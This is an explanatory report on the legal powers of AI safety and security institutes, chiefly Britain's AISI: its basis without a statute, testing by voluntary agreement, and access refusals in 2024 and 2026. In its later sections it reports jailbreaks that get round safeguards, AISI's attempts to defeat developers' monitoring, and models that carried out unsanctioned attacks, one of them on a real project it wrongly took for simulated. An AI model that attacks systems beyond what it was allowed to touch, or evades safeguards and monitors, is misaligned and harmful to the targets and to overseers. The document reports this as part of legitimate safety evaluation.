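# What powers AI safety and security institutes have: the gap between assessing risk and enforcing obligations

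## What an AI safety or security institute is, and what counts as a legal power

An AI safety or security institute is a state body that mainly tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have since set up or designated their own. The British body began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026.

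Most AI safety and security institutes can ask a company for its model but cannot require the company to provide it. What such a requirement would involve, and who could give an institute the power to impose it, are legal questions.

### What the institutes test, and why governments wanted them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a general-purpose model on a very broad body of text, code and often images, and customers use that single model for many purposes, some of them in safety-critical industries. Any definition of a frontier model has to be relative because the most capable models keep changing. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in England in November 2023, defines frontier models by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

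In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as one capable enough that it *could* pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will have a dangerous capability, and they wanted rules to apply before anyone had found such a capability. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. That is a bigger problem for legislators than for researchers, because a parliament cannot put duties on frontier developers until it has settled who they are.

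The same paper gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to stop people misusing a model once it is released, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. These problems make testing most useful before release, when only the developer has the model. Pre-deployment access, meaning access to test a model before customers or the public can use it, is therefore important.

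An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), by May 2024 AISI had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks and whether they could provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology usable for harm as well as good. It had also tested whether models could carry out sequences of actions on their own in ways that people might find hard to control, and whether users could get round the safeguards with a "jailbreak", a prompt or trick that makes a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse.

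Testing of this kind grew quickly inside AI companies and a few non-profit groups in late 2022 and early 2023, and governments were far behind. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that companies should not mark their own homework. His government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023 and had turned it into AISI by November.

Araujo and colleagues studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the first wave, as they stood in the autumn of 2024. They found that these were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Researchers were central to the institutes' work, and the American and British institutes had recruited Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the best-known people in the field. Each institute sat under a ministry, such as the Department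 for Science, Innovation and Technology in Britain or the Department of Commerce in the United States.

Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes were better off without regulatory powers, because small expert teams could then move fast and avoid both the procedures that come with formal authority and the politics of regulating a large industry. This is plausible, but they were writing less than a year after the first institutes opened, when there was almost nothing to compare them with. The obvious comparison, the European Union's AI Office, had only started work that year. It does regulate, which is partly why the study left it out of the first wave.

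### Five powers

For an institute, a legal power is a right to demand something of a company, which breaks the law if it refuses. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has trained a frontier model, plans to release it next month and refuses to hand it over for testing.

The mildest power is the *power to require information*, a legal right to demand documents or answers, with a penalty for refusal. Larkfield would have to send its test results and safety plans or face a fine. It could still refuse to give the state access to the model, so the state would learn only what Larkfield knew or had written down.

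The *power to inspect and test* is a legal right to enter premises, examine systems or run evaluations without the owner's consent, so officials no longer have to depend on the company's own account. They could run their own tests on Larkfield's model even if Larkfield objected. Of the five powers, this is the closest to the institutes' daily work and the first they miss when a developer refuses.

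To remove a danger it knows about, the state needs the *power to order changes*, a legal right to direct a company to fix, limit or add safeguards to a product. If the tests showed that the model gave useful help with building a weapon, a body with this power could order Larkfield to train the model to refuse such requests before release. Anderljung and colleagues expected release with safeguards, a middle course between unrestricted release and no release, to be the right answer in many cases.

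The *power to prohibit* is a legal right to stop an activity, delay a release or have a product withdrawn. An authority with this power could forbid Larkfield to release the model next month, or make it take the model down afterwards. Licensing is a version of the same power in which release is unlawful until the authority agrees to it. If the authority is slow to decide, the company has to wait, whereas without licensing the public could be exposed to the model in the meantime.

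The last power is the *power to penalise*, a legal right to fine or prosecute, or to ask a court to do so. If Larkfield ignored the order and released the model anyway, the holder could fine it or take it to court. The other four powers depend on this one, because a demand for documents that a company can ignore without penalty is only a request.

A legislature can grant these powers separately and to different bodies. Anderljung and colleagues grouped the options in a similar way, into mechanisms that give regulators visibility (disclosure rules, monitoring, protection for whistleblowers) and mechanisms that secure compliance. For compliance, they considered a supervisory authority that could identify and sanction offenders, or licences for releasing and perhaps even developing frontier models. They thought voluntary certification would probably fall short without government backing. Theirs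 was a policy proposal supported by argument, since no such regime existed to study. The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who signed as individuals and did not necessarily support every claim.

### Why a ministry can build an institute but cannot compel a company

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013) sets out three sources of British ministers' authority: statute (acts of Parliament), the royal prerogative and the common law. The prerogative is what remains of the monarch's own powers, which ministers now exercise, including the power to make treaties. The common law is the law that judges have developed through their decisions.

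The common law is enough to set up an institute. It treats the Crown, the legal name for central government, as a person who can sign contracts, employ staff and hold property. A minister therefore needs no new act to hire researchers, rent an office, buy computing time or sign an agreement with an AI developer for early access to its models. The minister does need money, which Parliament controls.

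The Court of Appeal considered the limits of these capacities in *ex parte C*, a case from 2000 that the Constitution Committee discussed at length. The Health Secretary kept a list of people unsuitable to work with children, though no act authorised it. The judges found the list lawful because a private person could have kept one and keeping it did not in itself interfere with anyone's rights. It seems easier to defend as lawful a government team that tests models with the developer's permission and reports its findings.

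Some judges doubt that the common law should reach so far. In a 2008 case about the reorganisation of local councils, Lord Justice Carnwath followed *ex parte C* because it bound him, but expressed some sympathy for the older view that ministers have only statute and the prerogative to draw on. Another judge on the same bench distanced himself from those remarks. The Constitution Committee rejected the idea that ministers can do whatever a private individual can. They have to act rationally, respect human rights and the existing rights of private persons, and obey the rules on public spending. In a written answer in Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Scotland had already accepted on the government's behalf that there were limits to how far ministers should rely on acting without a statute. These doubts seem unlikely to threaten the existence of a small testing institute,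 because they concern what such a body may do to other people.

The law has been clear on that point since 1765, when the writer John Entick won a lawsuit over a search of his house. A Secretary of State had sent messengers to look for seditious papers, and they broke open his locks and boxes and took his books and papers. The judges found no law that allowed such a warrant, and they refused to accept that long official practice had made it lawful. They added that Parliament could make such seizures lawful if it thought them useful. Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, wrote in the London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* (2016) that one lasting result of the case is that ministers have no authority of their own to issue search or arrest warrants.

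The UK Supreme Court stated the rule more broadly in *Miller* (2017), a case about how Britain could leave the European Union. The court said that, as a basic feature of the constitution, ministers cannot normally use their powers to change domestic law unless an act of Parliament provides for it. Larkfield is currently free to keep its model to itself, so a duty to hand it over would change the company's legal position, as would a duty to delay a release or pay a fine. A minister would need an act of Parliament to impose any of these duties, however urgent the risk.

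Craig (2017) explains in *Miller Supreme Court Case Summary* that a statute displaces the prerogative in the field it occupies, and the Attorney General told the Lords committee that ministers' common-law powers are displaced in the same way. An act with detailed rules on model testing could therefore narrow the room for an institute's existing informal agreements with developers, unless Parliament preserved them.

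### Mandate, influence, statutory footing and power

Much of the confusion about what institutes can do comes from treating four different things as one. A *mandate* is what a government asks a body to do. For example, a mandate to "test the most advanced models before release" places a duty on the institute's staff but none on Larkfield. Two bodies with similar mandates can have very different powers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares CAISI with the American road-safety agency. Both test products for danger. The road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards, whereas CAISI has relied on companies to share details of their models voluntarily.

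*Influence* is the ability to change what a company does without having the right to compel it. An institute can have influence through its expertise, because a developer may value a second team looking for flaws. It can also publish its findings or take them to ministers, who can propose a law. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies risked tougher enforcement if they did not cooperate. If they are right, some of the institutes' influence comes from powers the state does not yet have but might take, and that influence should weaken if companies stop expecting legislation.

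An institute's influence also depends on how its own government treats it. By November 2026, according to ABC News, the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to transfer three of them there. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, but the centre has already lost publicity as a means of pressure because it no longer publishes its research.

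A body has a *statutory footing* when an act of the legislature, and not only a minister's decision, lays down its existence, duties or powers. This does not necessarily give it authority over others. Sir Granville Ram, then the government's most senior drafter of legislation, wrote in a 1945 memorandum quoted by the Constitution Committee that a statutory corporation "has no powers except those conferred upon it by or under statute". The committee criticised much of what Whitehall later read into the memorandum, but it agreed that the Crown is in a different position from statutory bodies such as local councils. An institute that left a ministry and was set up under its own act could therefore have less freedom than before if the drafters omitted something it used to do.

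If Parliament passed an act that created an AI institute, required it to test frontier models and report to Parliament every year, and required the minister to fund it, the institute would be harder to abolish, because closing it would take another act. It would not be completely safe. The Constitution Committee found that several public bodies had begun to wind themselves down before Parliament passed the Public Bodies Act 2011, which was to abolish them. The institute would also have a clear mandate and probably more standing with ministers and the press. But Larkfield could still legally refuse to hand over its model. To change that, Parliament would have to add one clause obliging developers to supply a model on demand and another penalising refusal. It could give those powers to the institute, or leave the institute to do the testing and give them to a minister or an existing regulator.

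## The British institute: its tasks and its legal basis

Ministers created AISI without an act of Parliament. They set out its tasks in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, presented it to Parliament in November 2023 as a command paper, which does not need a vote. On the day the paper was published, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute. The taskforce's researchers were the institute's first staff, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on.

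### What ministers told the institute to do

The paper gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission concerns what governments know, so AISI could fulfil it by warning ministers of every dangerous capability in good time, even if companies still released the models.

AISI was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and help information pass between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Companies would share information voluntarily. The department expected early evaluations to cover misuse by criminals and weapons-makers, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer effectively constrain a system. Harm to society included psychological effects, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. Openly published models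 were in scope, as were systems built for one task if they could do enough harm.

Donelan's department argued that the state should do this work because companies' own safety research followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. It also said that national security evaluations require very sensitive knowledge that only governments could use. That last reason seems the strongest, because a private auditor without access to secrets may not know what a dangerous answer about weapons looks like.

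The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". AISI would not declare any system safe or have responsibility for release decisions. The paper's list of definitions adds that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

Some of this caution had a scientific reason. The department accepted that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or prove that its safeguards work, and that testing might have fundamental limitations as a way to assess risk. An institute that doubts its own tests is right not to certify models as safe, but this doubt is not an argument against a power to inspect and test. If anything, an evaluator who may miss a danger needs full access to the model and enough time with it even more.

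The paper gives less detail about what happens after a worrying result. AISI would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. The government would also share results with countries where a model was due for release, if it could do so securely. The word "appropriately" leaves the choice of audience to the government, and nothing in the paper entitles the public or Parliament to see a result. The department also wanted AISI to be a trusted go-between for AI companies, because competition law and worries about trade secrets can stop them from sharing their findings with one another.

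The paper contains only one phrase about companies fixing the problems AISI finds. The department said it was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's work, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". Suppose AISI had tested a model from the invented company Larkfield in 2023 and found that it helped users build a weapon. AISI could have told Larkfield and ministers, and the ministers could have asked Larkfield to act.

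Even the institute's access to the models was unsettled at the start. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and the department could say only that it would seek the same for the institute.

### The change of name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, the Labour government's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the team's essential remit. He said its work concerned serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Other parts of his department would deal with bias and discrimination.

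On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that he had told the institute to take the lead in testing AI models "wherever they come from". He had also launched a new team inside it to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He added that the new name would bring the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body.

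Some observers disliked the direction of these changes. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* read the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where it thought such models brought serious risks, including cyber vulnerabilities. The trade magazine Computing read the change as a retreat, reporting in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* that AISI would drop its focus on bias, free speech and the risks of AI and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

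Kyle answered that nothing essential had changed, because these were "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is wrong as a description of the founding paper, in which bias, discrimination and effects on democracy made up much of one of the four areas that Donelan's department listed for early testing. It is much closer to the truth about the institute's practice, since none of the tests that Araujo and colleagues recorded up to May 2024 was for bias.

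Computing's version is also overstated. Kyle kept the risk that models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them, and cited the warning on this point in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some work on society also continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed among its research areas how AI systems could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy.

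AISI's work probably changed only modestly, and critics of the change have a better case about how easily it was made. A minister removed part of the published mandate in a conference announcement, gave the institute new instructions and told Parliament afterwards. In May 2025 the institute published a new research agenda. The trade association techUK noted in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) that the institute's mission had been "refined" at the same time to focus on the most serious risks. A later minister who wanted AISI to stop studying loss of control could use the same method.

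### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately broke up the science department. His government announced the change in a written statement on 21 July. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reports that Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said the reorganisation would take practical effect that day "where possible". AISI was among the teams that moved.

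Official accounts give different names for AISI's new home. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, assigned responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government. Two days later, a press release, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, assigned AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which Burnham had just created to bring together 10 Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and the cabinet. The two descriptions overlap, but AISI is formally part of the Cabinet Office, according to its entry on the government's website in November 2026. At the end of that month, the institute's own website still placed it in the abolished department.

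The move brought AISI closer to power, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends cabinet. AISI now sits alongside an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the one of 2023, whose job is to direct the government's AI strategy and use AI for growth and better public services. The arrangement could help if a finding needs the prime minister's attention within hours. It also puts the people who look for risks from AI in the same part of government as those promoting its use, although that was already true in the science department.

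Hannah White, chief executive of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called the new office for the prime minister "long overdue". But her colleague Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the end of the science department a mistake. She argued that AI policy no longer had a single department that could consider it alongside other technologies, and that reorganisations cost money, take up staff time and create uncertainty. Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned publicly that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Downing Street replied that spreading the department's functions would build technology into the drive for economic growth.

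The AI Security Institute was large for an institute of its kind. In June 2026 its website listed funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* says the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, which is probably funding for several years, since it is between three and four times the annual figure. The institute's job advertisement *Director AISI* put its total staff at about 200 in June 2026 and offered the next director between £100,000 and £162,500 a year.

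The leadership has changed often. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the science department in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security. The 2026 advertisement described two equal leaders: a director for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer for the science. By 30 November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whose names are on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed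 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### What follows from having no statute

In less than three years, ministers turned a taskforce into an institute, renamed it, narrowed its published remit, gave it a criminal misuse team and moved it to another department. None of this required an act of Parliament, and neither would merging AISI with another body or closing it. Even the science department, which was far bigger, lasted little more than three years. AISI's main protection is political, because closing a well-known institute that other governments have copied would be embarrassing, and its staff would be hard to replace.

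The institute's funding is not guaranteed either. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the institute a permanent feature and promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute continued to demonstrate a need for that level of public funds. Ministers would judge that need, and the promise did not bind them or their successors.

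The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no legal independence from the government it advises. In October 2026 its website still described it as a directorate, meaning a division of a department. The director is a civil servant who advises ministers. The advertisement for the post asked for someone who could secure cooperation from AI developers "while maintaining independence and public trust", but the director has to rely on character and reputation to do this, because no act of Parliament protects the post or guarantees a right to publish.

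In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This was a frank warning to a government that is counting on AI for growth. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, which he could have kept private. In the same announcement, he gave AISI two more tasks by offering its expertise to other countries and saying that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

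No statute requires companies to cooperate with AISI. Ministers can instruct the institute to test models "wherever they come from", as Kyle did, but the instruction binds only the institute. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements. A developer breaks no law if it declines to sign one, or if it lets AISI test a model and then ignores the results.

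The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pressed this point in a 2026 Commons exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. She said that AISI's work before release had not prevented Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review "our voluntary approach". The minister answered that some of those images were already illegal and that discussions on further policy were continuing. The Grok case shows a gap, since the law on illegal images applies once someone has made them. A power over release would have closed that gap only if somebody had tested for this harm beforehand.

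### Promises of legislation, July 2024 to the end of 2025

Labour had promised to change this in its 2024 election manifesto, which committed the party to binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Labour government was more cautious in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out its plans for new laws. It said it would "seek to establish" appropriate legislation to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. The speech did not specify the requirements, who would enforce them or when they would begin, and the government's list of bills for the session contained no AI bill.

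Kyle went further at a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024. He said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that runs its daily work with some independence from ministers. Binding agreements would have given the state something like a power to inspect and test, provided that the act penalised companies that broke them. It is unclear how the act could have bound a developer that had never signed an agreement, unless it imposed the duty directly. Arm's-length status, if Parliament had written it into an act, would have given AISI a statutory footing but no power over companies.

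By the following February, the emphasis had moved away from legislation. Kyle's written statement and his letter to Onwurah about the institute's future describe partnerships with companies and the security services, but mention neither a bill nor a statutory footing. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill by at least a year because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

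In July 2025 a Member of Parliament followed up on the promise by asking whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, did not commit to doing so. In the reply, *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" and that the existing expert regulators were best placed to do it.

In October 2025, a peer asked whether the government planned to expand AISI's advisory role "to include binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 28 October without saying yes or no. Her answer, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), described AISI as committed to rigorous research into the most serious emerging risks. She repeated that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and noted that data protection, competition and equality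 law already applied. She ended by saying that the government was committed to making sure the UK was prepared for the changes AI would bring.

Both answers rely on regulating AI at the point of use, which is sensible for much AI. If a bank uses Larkfield's model to decide who gets a loan, the financial regulator already supervises the bank and knows what unfair lending looks like. But the King's Speech had been about developers. The financial regulator has no reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen, and it probably lacks the expertise to find out. Regulation at the point of use also starts too late for dangers that arise when a model is released or stolen, or while its developer is still training and testing it.

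The word "most" in both answers left room for a separate law on the few most powerful models, so the government had not formally abandoned its promise. But by the end of 2025 ministers had introduced no bill to bind frontier developers or to put AISI on a statutory footing. The institute entered 2026 with the legal position Donelan had given it in 2023, and MPs and peers took up the question again that year.

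## Testing by agreement, and what happens when access is refused

AISI has no right of access to any model, so it tests each one on terms agreed with its developer. By November 2024 its testing partners included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Less than two years later, Anthropic launched a model without giving it to AISI, and the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold back other models.

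### How a test by agreement works

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is willing to cooperate. It might begin by signing a memorandum of understanding with AISI, a written statement of what both sides intend that courts do not normally enforce. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, Google DeepMind signed one on research in December 2025, and Microsoft announced a partnership on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. Google DeepMind says in a post copied by Longterm Wiki that its testing work with the institute began in November 2023, so the 2025 memorandum extended an existing partnership.

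Larkfield and AISI would then have to agree on what access the testers get. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the AI Security Institute asked for much more access than a customer gets. Besides the version due for release, it wanted a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful instructions. It wanted to switch the safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples the testers chose. It also wanted the results of the company's own tests and regular conversations with the engineers who knew the model best.

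Some developers have since met a good part of that wish list. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for sharing tools and details of safeguards that they do not make public. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in July 2026 AISI was testing models from both companies in configurations that customers could not buy. That month AISI also described its attempts to defeat AI companies' internal monitoring systems.

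Other outside researchers usually get much less access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that these researchers often could not reach base models (models before their final training) or the filters around a product, and that leading developers did not share training data or usage information. AISI's 2024 list does not include training data either.

The time available for testing depends mostly on the release date, which the company sets. AISI described three levels of effort in 2024. An automated check takes a few days, or up to two weeks with quality control and a report. If the check turns up something worrying, AISI spends another week or two on tests that need more manual work. For a big jump in capability, AISI wants several weeks, so that experts can probe the model at length and, in some cases, volunteers can attempt tasks with and without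 the model's help. AISI called this an ideal it was still working towards.

Because the window is short, AISI designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives. This preparation can take far longer than the test. AISI spent five months building and securing the simulated company network on which it tested two OpenAI models in late 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful attempt by GPT-6 Astra took more than 42 hours. A window of a few days would therefore allow little repetition unless many attempts ran in parallel.

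AISI and developers both have secrets to protect. AISI limits each project to a named list of staff and uses code names for companies and individual tests. In return, it wants developers to promise not to log what its testers type, since a company that could read the questions could train its model to do well on them. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, addresses the same problem for outside testers generally, in a matrix of forms of access and the risks of each.

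AISI aims to report to the developer before release, while there is still time to fix problems. It can suggest fixes, but Larkfield would decide whether to make them. Larkfield might not hear about every finding, because in 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about those that involve national security.

The government decides what the public learns from these tests. AISI has published results that embarrass the companies that gave it access, including its finding in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Developers seem unlikely to have a general veto over publication, though AISI's 2024 account of its methods does not explain what happens if one objects.

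So outsiders know who AISI's main partners are and roughly what it asks of them, but not which models each company has agreed to submit, how early, or on what conditions. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In *Grok*, Narayan (2026) gave the same answer in March to a question about xAI's model.

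Ministers disclose more when the news is good. In June 2026, one told the Lords that AISI was among only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief. Even the official total of models tested is little help in tracking AISI's access over time. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told MPs in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models, and he repeated the figure in April 2026, although AISI had published results on at least two new models in between.

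### Why the depth of access matters

Imagine that AISI could use only the version of Larkfield's model that customers will get. A tester asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the model refuses. The tester has learned that the safeguards blocked that wording of the question, but not whether the model could answer it without them. This matters because someone else may find a wording that gets past them. By December 2025 AISI had found some way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

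Testing a helpful-only version shows what the model can do, but may exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do with it. When AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI had tried, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI needs the helpful-only version to measure the danger if the safeguards fail, and the version with safeguards to judge how easily they fail.

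A model may also have abilities that simple questions do not bring out. To find these, testers try different prompts, give the model software tools, or fine-tune it. AISI admitted in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would. In 2026 it found that models scored differently when it allowed them more computing power during a test.

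A reassuring result from a shallow test is therefore much weaker evidence than a worrying one. If testers using the ordinary interface get Larkfield's model to help build a weapon, AISI has learned something important with very little access. If the model doesn't help, the cause may be its safeguards, a poor prompt, too little computing power or a lack of ability, and testers need deeper access to find out which.

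Access to a model's reasoning helps explain why the model acts as it does. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI examined the raw chain of thought of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The model had attacked a real software project during a test. AISI found from the chain of thought that Mythos 5 often justified such attacks by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, which the attack alone would not have revealed.

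Some limits on testing remain however much a developer shares, even if an institute has a legal right to the model. AISI's simulated network in late 2026 had no human defenders and no cloud services, so the tests gave little evidence about the risk to a company with a competent security team.

### The missing models of 2024

AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. By May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had complained that the institute could not get access to some developers' models for pre-release testing. The committee thought such refusals broke the agreement made at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, it asked the next government to name the developers and publish their reasons.

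Also in May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safety first?*, which cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access to their latest models that it had requested. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the committee's complaint.

Naming the companies would have been an easy sanction to impose. It needs no act of Parliament, and a developer that has promised access in front of other governments has some reputation to lose. Ministers have since chosen not to name them, as Narayan's refusals to comment show. This probably makes work easier for AISI's staff, who have to keep negotiating with the same companies, but it also lets a developer refuse AISI access without the public finding out.

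Access did improve. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In November and December 2024, it published the results of pre-release tests it had run with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### September and October 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to suspend access to both. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government lifted the controls by the end of the month, though Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. AISI was nevertheless running Mythos 5 in a test on 28 July. By then, British lawmakers were warning that the UK's AI strategy depended on access to models under American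 control, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. On 9 September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access to it. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. It was still open to some outside scrutiny, since on the same day it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cyber incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

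AISI confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs were away.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which AISI's director Henry de Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it had not lost all early access. Mint quotes another line, in which he credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with letting it test "a range of models" that marked jumps in capability across the industry. That range did not include the Anthropic model, although Anthropic had been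 among AISI's closest partners.

Later in September Politico reported that the problem was wider. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and another person familiar with the request. The US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said only that it continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and ministers never publicly confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

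It is still unclear why Anthropic withheld that model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the American request led it to do so. Mint says only that Anthropic appears to have followed the request, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. A British legal duty might have changed Anthropic's mind if it acted on its own, but if it was following the White House, the duty would have subjected it to conflicting demands from two governments.

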